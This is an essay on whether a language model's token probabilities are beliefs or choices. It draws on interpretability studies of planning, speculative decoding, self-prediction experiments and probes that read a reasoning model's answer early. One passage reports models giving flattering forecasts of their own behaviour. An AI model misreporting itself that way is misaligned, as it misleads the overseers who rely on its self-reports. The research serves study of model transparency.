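The requirement is easy to meet, because including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But a very small probability can still cause problems. Wyeth, who studies a similar agent, leaves open what happens when learning brings the probability of an action close to zero. The robot that was 99 per cent sure of its own policy shows one risk, because it estimated the value of starting entirely from policies it thought it was almost certainly not following.

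## A language model choosing its next token

Self-AIXI uses one set of numbers to predict its actions and another to choose among them. A language model has only one set, the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities normally determine how often it outputs each token, so it is hard to tell whether the model is predicting or choosing.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes the standard way a language model produces text. The model reads the text so far and, in one pass through its network, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A short, ordinary program called the sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the sampler draws a marker that ends the answer.

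*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". Ignoring all other tokens, suppose a model gives "a" a probability of 0.3 and "an" a probability of 0.7. If the sampler draws "an", the model might give "accountant" a probability of 0.8 on the next pass. It would then write "an accountant" with an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. After "a", it would need a different word, such as "bookkeeper".

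### Belief or disposition

Developers first train a language model to give a high probability to the token that comes next in text that people have written. During this training, the 0.7 for "an" is a forecast of what another writer wrote. When the model produces its own text, there is no other writer to predict, but the same calculation still gives 0.7, and the sampler picks "an" 70 per cent of the time.

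The 0.7 would be a perfectly accurate forecast of the model's own output, but only because the sampler uses it unchanged. Most samplers have a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of one half, the sampler squares each probability, turning 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.09 and 0.49, then rescales the results to add up to one, giving about 0.16 and 0.84. The network's computation is the same, but "an" now comes out 84 per cent of the time. If the 0.7 were a belief about the model's own output, changing the temperature would make it wrong. It is more natural to call it a disposition, which a user can strengthen or weaken from outside.

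The crowding-out thesis restricts beliefs, not dispositions. On Friday, Ines can keep whatever tendency she has to choose Lyon, as long as she doesn't estimate it while she chooses. If the 0.7 is a disposition, it breaks no rule of Levi's or Spohn's. If it is a belief about what the model will do, and each token is a choice, the model violates the strong thesis at every token. It would still satisfy Rabinowicz's weak thesis, because the standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero or one.

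Levi and Spohn wrote about people, and the researchers who experiment on language models don't discuss either of them. Each step from language models to the thesis is therefore an inference.

Most developers train their models further after text prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in answers that score well. The 0.7 then no longer has to match how often people write "an" in such a sentence, because it depends partly on which answers scored well.

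Hieronymi observes that a decision, like a prediction, gives a person a view of her future, but one based on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence. She contrasts this with someone who lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts the walk without having decided to take it. After reinforcement learning, the 0.7 is a little more like the view that comes with a decision, since it reflects the answer's purpose. But a score during training is not the model's reason for writing "an". The further training therefore weakens the case for calling the number a belief, but doesn't show that the model decides anything.

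### What the model might be choosing

Hutter's definitions specify which of AIXI's acts belong to which choice, but a language model could be choosing a token, a sentence, a whole answer or a command to other software.

The network doesn't pick the next token itself; it sets the probabilities from which a sampler draws. If Hájek's wine drinker made her choice when she decided to toss a coin, then the model's option at each step is likewise a set of probabilities, such as 30% for one token and 70% for another. The token is then an outcome, which can have a probability like any other. But if the sampler always takes the most probable token, the network's forward pass does settle which token comes out.

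Units larger than a token are often more useful. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers may want to explain why a model refused a request, even when no single word expresses the refusal. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but no" use different tokens but are the same act in any ordinary sense.

Models can also make tool calls, which are strings of tokens that other software runs as commands, for example to send an email. The software usually waits for the whole string, so a model that has written half of it can still turn it into something harmless. Similarly, the participants in Schultze-Kraft's experiment could start to move a foot and still avoid pressing the button.

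The thesis gives no reason to treat each token as a separate choice, since Spohn lets one decision fix a whole course of acts. If the computation before an answer's first word already settles how the answer will end, the whole answer is one choice, which the model carries out in the later tokens. If each forward pass settles only one token, the later tokens are later choices. Experiments can help show which is true.

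### How researchers found a planned rhyme

Each pass through the model produces probabilities for the next token only, but later passes can use its intermediate results, called activations. A pass could therefore compute information that helps to choose tokens well beyond the next one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why activations might contain information about later tokens. A model might compute something now because it will need it later, which they called pre-caching, or what it computes for the next token might also happen to be useful later, which they called breadcrumbs. To separate these, they trained models so that no computation got credit for helping with later tokens. They found little pre-caching in small models the size of GPT-2, and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly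 Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a follow-up on Google's Gemma 2, found that the activations that best revealed the next few tokens were mostly ones the model was already using for its immediate prediction, which again supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something much more like planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

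To check, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then traced back from "rabbit" in the output and found contributing features at the newline, the token that separates the two lines. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line.

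Because the copy was imperfect, the researchers tested this result by changing the activations of the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and it changed the last word only at the newline.

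The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like a". In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". (One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".)

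The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the copy of it may have lacked a feature for the planned word. They also say their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

A newer method gives a similar result for a larger model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 writes a line of a couplet, the descriptions show it planning to end the line with "rabbit". Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the descriptions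 can be wrong and sometimes include details that the text doesn't contain.

The "rabbit" feature is more like a plan than a forecast of the last word, because it helps to produce the word it represents. Clara's forecast that she would be cruel, by contrast, didn't make her cruel. The feature resembles only a loose plan, since two candidates were active at the newline and adding a word failed to change the ending in 30 per cent of cases.

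### How general the planning is

Hanna and Ameisen think researchers have used the word "planning" too freely. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used a model's activations on a prompt to predict how long its answer would be and which multiple-choice option it would pick, and they called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that one could also predict many tokens ahead when a model is only counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan. They say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write both a later word and the words that lead up to it.

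The accountant sentence tests this, because a model has to anticipate "accountant" to know to write "an". Hanna and Ameisen tried it on Qwen3 models. The model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was required, and the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers suppressed the features for the planned word, the models that had succeeded did worse on "an".

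The same models planned much less in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models mostly started the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end of the second.

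Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered activations at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a couplet about a brick house, Gemma 2 9B switched from "every trick" to "sun and rain". But in most of the models the method worked well only at the last word of the first line, not at the newline after it. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so altering the activations there may change which word the model tries to rhyme with, rather than a plan for how to rhyme with it.

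*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the newline after a couplet's first line with the last word of that line. The researchers replaced a model's activations with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, doing this at the newline produced the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines, though the test used only five pairs of couplets. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect. A simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline in these models too, but the models didn't use that information and still relied on the last word of the first line. In ordinary prose, the classifier predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies.

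The results for small models are even more negative. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) studied four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a word's feature at the newline, the new line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. When he replaced everything at the newline, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He thinks this limits where the Haiku result holds but doesn't refute it, partly because his method of finding features could miss some kinds of plan.

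Small models do seem to plan in some other tasks. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" without any sign of having planned "habit". But they did find planning when the same model wrote short programs. One program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in the programming language. Just before the model wrote a comma, its features already pointed to the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The model improvised on other programs, and sometimes on the very next token.

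How much a single pass settles varies with the model, the task and the token. It may also vary with training. During text prediction, the training text supplies the correct next token even if the model guessed wrong, so a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is still given the "an" that comes before it. In reinforcement learning, the model often has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on it to plan.

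### Guessing the next token to save time

Running a large model once for every token is slow. Speculative decoding, which *When Is a Draft Accepted?* credits to two papers from 2023, speeds up generation by using a faster model to predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in a single pass.

Suppose the cheap model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4, while the large model's own probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The cheap model draws a guess from its probabilities. According to the rule in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), the large model accepts a guess with a probability equal to its own figure divided by the cheap model's, or always if its own figure is at least as high. It therefore accepts "a" half the time (0.3/0.6) and "an" every time:

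"a" guessed and accepted = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

"an" guessed and accepted = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

guess rejected = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall. Here that is only "an", so every rejected "a" is replaced by "an". The final probabilities are 0.3 for "a" and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for "an", exactly what they would be without the draft model.

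This works even if the guesses are bad. If the smaller model always guessed "a", the large model would accept 30 per cent of the guesses and replace the rest with "an". Better guesses only save more time. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the acceptance rate as the overlap between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 in the earlier example.

The replacement rule is essential to keep the forecast from affecting the choice. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* mentions a popular shortcut that draws the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities. In the example, "a" would then come out with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 rather than 0.3.

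According to *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), when there are several guesses, the large model checks them in order and discards everything after the first rejection, because the later guesses were based on a token that is no longer in the text. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token from its own probabilities. With four guesses and an independent 0.7 chance of accepting each, one pass produces an average of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.24, or about 2.8 tokens, instead of one.

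Rabinowicz argued that a probability for one's own act could save effort, while Spohn held that it plays no part in finding the best act. With the exact rule, a forecast one token ahead saves time without changing the choice. The guesses usually come from a separate model, so this isn't self-prediction and the thesis would allow it. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the guesses come from. If the large model guessed its own next token using less computation, it would still choose "an" 70 per cent of the time.

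### One token away

Speculative decoding also suggests that clock time is a poor way to separate a later choice from the present one. When the large model accepts four of a smaller model's guesses at once, four tokens arrive together instead of one after another, with the same probabilities. Adding the smaller model shouldn't change the number of choices.

Requiring new information and a fresh evaluation for each separate choice also gives odd results. The sampler's draw is new information, like the result of a coin toss, and the next pass evaluates what to write given that result. So every token would be a separate choice, even the second half of "rabbit" if the model writes the word as two tokens. But if the sampler always takes the most probable token, nothing unforeseeable happens between passes, so a thousand tokens would count as one choice.

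Requiring a later choice to be independent of the present options has the opposite problem. Nearly every later token depends at least slightly on the present one, so almost nothing the model writes later would count as a later choice, not even the last word of a long essay.

The best guide to what a model is choosing now, rather than later, again seems to be what its present computation can settle and is working to settle, though this too is an inference. In Jacopin's small models, the pass at the newline settles the first word of the line and leaves the rhyme for later. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, that pass strongly influences the rhyme, but the model still runs a new pass and samples separately for each word. The rhyme is therefore still a later choice by Spohn's strict standard, which leaves no room for reconsidering, though the line and its rhyme could be one choice by a looser standard.

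Suppose the model is choosing only between "a" and "an" and has credences about what it will write. If it would write "accountant" next with probability 0.8 after "an" and zero after "a", an overall forecast of 0.56 for "accountant" would imply a probability of 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 for "an". As with Nora's season ticket, the strong thesis rules out the overall forecast and allows only the two conditional ones.

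It isn't clear that models contain such forecasts. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that activations preserve information about correct continuations that the model doesn't write. A forecast for each option would require such information. But Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that information about a possible future doesn't show that a model has worked through that future or used it to choose. He tried to read from activations which of two unchosen routes would lead onwards. His method was right 52.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, though he doesn't conclude that the information was absent. He also notes that activations recorded before a model outputs a token may still come after it has in effect committed to that token.

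If a model had such forecasts and they were close together, it would, like Nora, lose little under the strong thesis. But if it is choosing between "Sure" and "Sorry" in reply to a request for a recipe, the chance that it will give the recipe might be 95 per cent after "Sure" and 2 per cent after "Sorry". Until the sampler has drawn the first word, the thesis allows no forecast narrower than 2 to 95 per cent.

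## A language model asked what it will answer

A model choosing between "Sure" and "Sorry" has already received the request for the recipe. Someone could instead ask it beforehand, in a separate conversation, whether it would give the recipe to a user who asked for it. The model doesn't face that choice yet, so under the crowding-out thesis it can still predict its answer. Researchers test the accuracy of such predictions by asking for one, then making the request and comparing the model's response with what it predicted.

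### Asking first and checking afterwards

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They described a question to a model and asked it to predict some property of its own answer. For example, the question might be whether a company should charge customers for software updates, and the model had to predict whether it would recommend the option that makes more money. In a separate conversation, they asked the model the question itself and checked whether its answer matched the prediction.

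Models were bad at predicting their own answers at first, so the researchers trained each one further on examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of question. They also trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's answers. If the examples contained everything that helps with prediction, the two models should do about equally well. But Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time.

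In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer the questions differently, without giving it any new examples of forecasts. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. They concluded that models have some access to facts about themselves that their training examples don't contain. The advantage didn't extend to longer outputs, such as stories.

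### Knowing oneself or knowing language models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated the training on four newer models. Accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, and from 52.9 to 64.7 per cent in Gemma 4 31B. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 40 per cent. These results show that models can learn the task, but not that a model learns to predict its own answers better than another model could predict them.

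Results conflict on whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. A Qwen model could beat Llama at predicting Llama, although one other pair of models did show the advantage. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that outside models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by other models, even stronger models.

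Even a clear advantage in self-prediction would be hard to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may just differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online post about the original experiment, made a similar objection using a statistical analogy. Two curves of the same kind, each fitted to half of a data set, may well predict each other better than a different kind of curve would, but that would not make them introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned, but denies that the results show any awareness of how the model processes a question.

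Blandfort and Pawar also asked models about their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. They tested nine kinds of behaviour in models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When the models had only a description of the situation, their forecasts barely correlated with what they did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback, whatever the subject.

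Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well (a correlation of 0.28). The models' answers seemed to reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering bias when the question was about the models themselves.

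Training a model on a record of its own behaviour helped only with the kind of forecast it had practised. The training also changed that behaviour, so a forecast that fitted the record perfectly could already be out of date.

The crowding-out thesis doesn't require a forecast to be good or to rest on private knowledge. Ines's 80 per cent for Lyon would have been a forecast of a later choice even if her friend could have forecast that choice just as well.

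### Forecasting by choosing

A model could predict its advice about charging for software updates in two ways. It could rely on a tendency, such as recommending the profitable option in eight cases out of ten. Or it could consider the company's situation, find that charging seems best, and report that it would recommend charging. The second method is like that of Liu and Price's hotel guest, who could say whether he expected to order toast only by deciding whether to order it. A model that uses this method may have made the choice early and described it as a forecast.

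Another reader of the post raised this worry, saying that a hypothetical version of a question seems more like a rephrasing than a test of introspection. The reply was that models do badly at hypothetical questions without special training, so the two versions can't be equivalent for them. This only partly answers the worry, because the model may already work out its advice when it reads the hypothetical question, and need training only to turn that advice into a report about itself.

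Changing the reasons for the choice can help distinguish the two methods. Suppose the researcher adds that the company's main rival has made its updates free, and the model now recommends free updates. If it still forecasts that it would recommend charging, the forecast can't be a report of the deliberation that produces its advice. If the forecast changes too, the result is ambiguous, because a good forecaster would also take the news into account. Karl, for example, raised his forecast of wearing shorts when he learned that it was 21 degrees, before he had begun to choose.

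A more informative test changes the model's choice without telling the model, which training can do by altering what it recommends in response to the same question. Its forecasts should then change if it makes them by working through the choice, but not if it relies on a stored record. GPT-4o's forecasts mostly changed, but they matched its new behaviour only 35.4 per cent of the time.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a stronger effect of this kind. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They also trained it to keep answering the questions as it had before training, but its answers still shifted a little. When its old and new behaviour called for different reports, its report matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, even though every report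 it was trained on described the old behaviour.

They then tested whether the report and the answer came from the same computation. They took two questions that led to different answers and copied activations from one to the other, once while the model was answering and once while it was reporting what it would answer. Copies that changed the answer also tended to change the report, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both tasks involve reading the same question. In a model that hadn't been held to its old answers, and whose reports fitted its old behaviour better, the correlation was only 0.53.

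So the trained model seems to forecast largely by using the computation that produces its choice. But the forecast need not be an early decision in Spohn's sense. In tests like these, the model forecasts and chooses in separate conversations and carries no memory from one to the other. When the real question comes, it works out the answer again, and its earlier forecast doesn't commit it to anything. The model is more like the person in Hájek's example who predicts his twin's dinner by choosing his own, because the twin always chooses as he does. If the forecast and the choice were in one conversation, the model would read its forecast before choosing, and the forecast could then work as a resolution.

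Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, came closer to separating a forecast from an early choice. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and measured how often each model chose each option after written reasoning and how often it chose each immediately. They also had the model forecast, without reasoning, how likely it was to choose each option after reasoning. GPT 5.2's forecasts were much closer than its immediate choices to the choices it made after reasoning, which would not be expected if the forecasts only restated the immediate choices.

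The measure of closeness makes this result less decisive than it looks. Suppose a model chooses option A 70 per cent of the time after reasoning. If q is the probability of A in the immediate choice or the forecast, its distance from the considered choice is

0.7 × ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/(1 − q)).

The distance is zero if q is 0.7. If the model immediately chooses A 95 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.32, while a forecast of 80 per cent gives 0.03. But a forecast of 50 per cent, which needs no self-knowledge, gives 0.08 and is also closer than the immediate choice. A model that only became less extreme when asked to forecast could therefore pass the test.

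Naphade and colleagues also examined attention in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma when it forecast its choice than when it chose immediately. The researchers conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis, like the one written reasoning would produce. If so, asking for a forecast may have made the model think harder about the dilemma itself, and the forecast may be better because the model is in effect making a better choice early.

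### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before they answer. Researchers can try to find out the answer before the chain ends. They can cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once, or train a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations.

How early these methods succeed depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence saved 80 per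 cent of the text on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with little loss of accuracy.

For some problems, a model's answer seems impossible to predict from its internal states until the end. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, had models count how often a digit appeared in a sequence and say whether the total was odd or even. Their probe's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90 per cent.

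The clearest early readings come from choices between two actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed two models on two sets of tasks where the models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random case where the model called the tool above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored over 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. The score fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's first reading agreed with its last more than 80 per cent of the time.

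A probe could score high by detecting features of the request that make one action the obvious choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with predictions from the text alone, for a model deciding whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, the probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything, while the text-only prediction scored 0.621. With reasoning switched on, the probe did little better than the text-only prediction, and the decision seemed to form during the reasoning.

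### Changing the activity

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed the activations towards or away from calling a tool. The intervention reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of choices, depending on the model and the task. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When its activations were pushed towards calling a tool, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

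Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, got similar results with five smaller models that reason in writing only when asked. Probes predicting the answer before the reasoning began scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Pushing the models' activations along the direction the probe had found often reversed the answer, more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. The same method changed few answers in a model trained for reasoning.

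Both teams kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reversals show that this kind of activity can change a choice, but not that the model had chosen before it began to reason. Similarly, if a friend repeated the case for Turin all through Friday and Ines changed her mind, it wouldn't follow that she had decided on Monday.

A probe may also detect something other than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, noticed that a model weighing several candidates has to name them, and that its activations just before a name must help produce it. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a candidate it would later reject. The probe identified the coming name 97 per cent of the time but the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one name with those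 from before another. The model then wrote the other name 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

Han and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Before the reasoning mentioned any option, a probe predicted the model's answer with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than guessing the most common letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent, so it was not just predicting the correct answer. The two tests differed in several ways, and Han and colleagues don't know which difference explains the opposite results.

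### When the deliberation is over

An answer can be predictable before anyone has settled on it, as Ines's choice was on Monday. A probe that predicts a tool call before the model starts reasoning may have detected an inclination that the reasoning could still reverse. To show that deliberation is over, researchers need evidence that further reasoning won't change the answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for such a point by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer. They kept only cases in which reasoning had made a large difference. The answer usually settled abruptly, often from one sentence to the next. In Gemma 4 this happened on average 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task, and in gpt-oss-20b 43 to 68 per cent. The models often went on to write sentences that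 seemed to recheck or doubt the answer.

The researchers then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the settling point, 95 per cent of answers stayed the same. When they changed a fifth of those before it and had the model answer at that point, only 61 per cent did. When they changed half of the later numbers, 72 per cent of answers stayed the same, so changes to the later text can still alter an answer, though they usually don't. A model that would revise its answer on finding an error has not finished deciding by Spohn's strict standard, but by a looser one it has decided and is checking its work.

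Other studies found that models settle on an answer at very different points in their reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that four reasoning models had nearly fixed whether they would refuse a request by the time they were a fifth of the way through their reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer a model gave without reasoning when forecasting world events matched its usual answer with reasoning on 67 per cent of questions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. This point came late because models could often answer correctly at the start, lose the answer partway through and then recover it.

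The strong thesis therefore applies to only part of a chain of thought. It rules out assigning any probability to the answer while the model is still settling it. Once the answer is settled, the model can have any degree of certainty about it, even with hundreds of words left to write. The model settles its answer at the last digit on the parity problem, but may do so before writing the first word on an easy factual question.

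The model doesn't see the probe's output, just as the participants in Schultze-Kraft's experiment couldn't see the voltages on their scalps, so none of these readings is the model's own forecast. If a probe gives a 95 per cent probability that the model will call a tool, the researcher has a prediction about someone else's choice, which the thesis allows.

The case would be different if the researcher put the 95 per cent figure into the model's text while the model was still reasoning. The model would then have evidence about its own present choice, as Hieronymi does when a trusted friend is sure she will adopt. Under the strong thesis, the model should leave the figure out of its reasoning about whether to call the tool.
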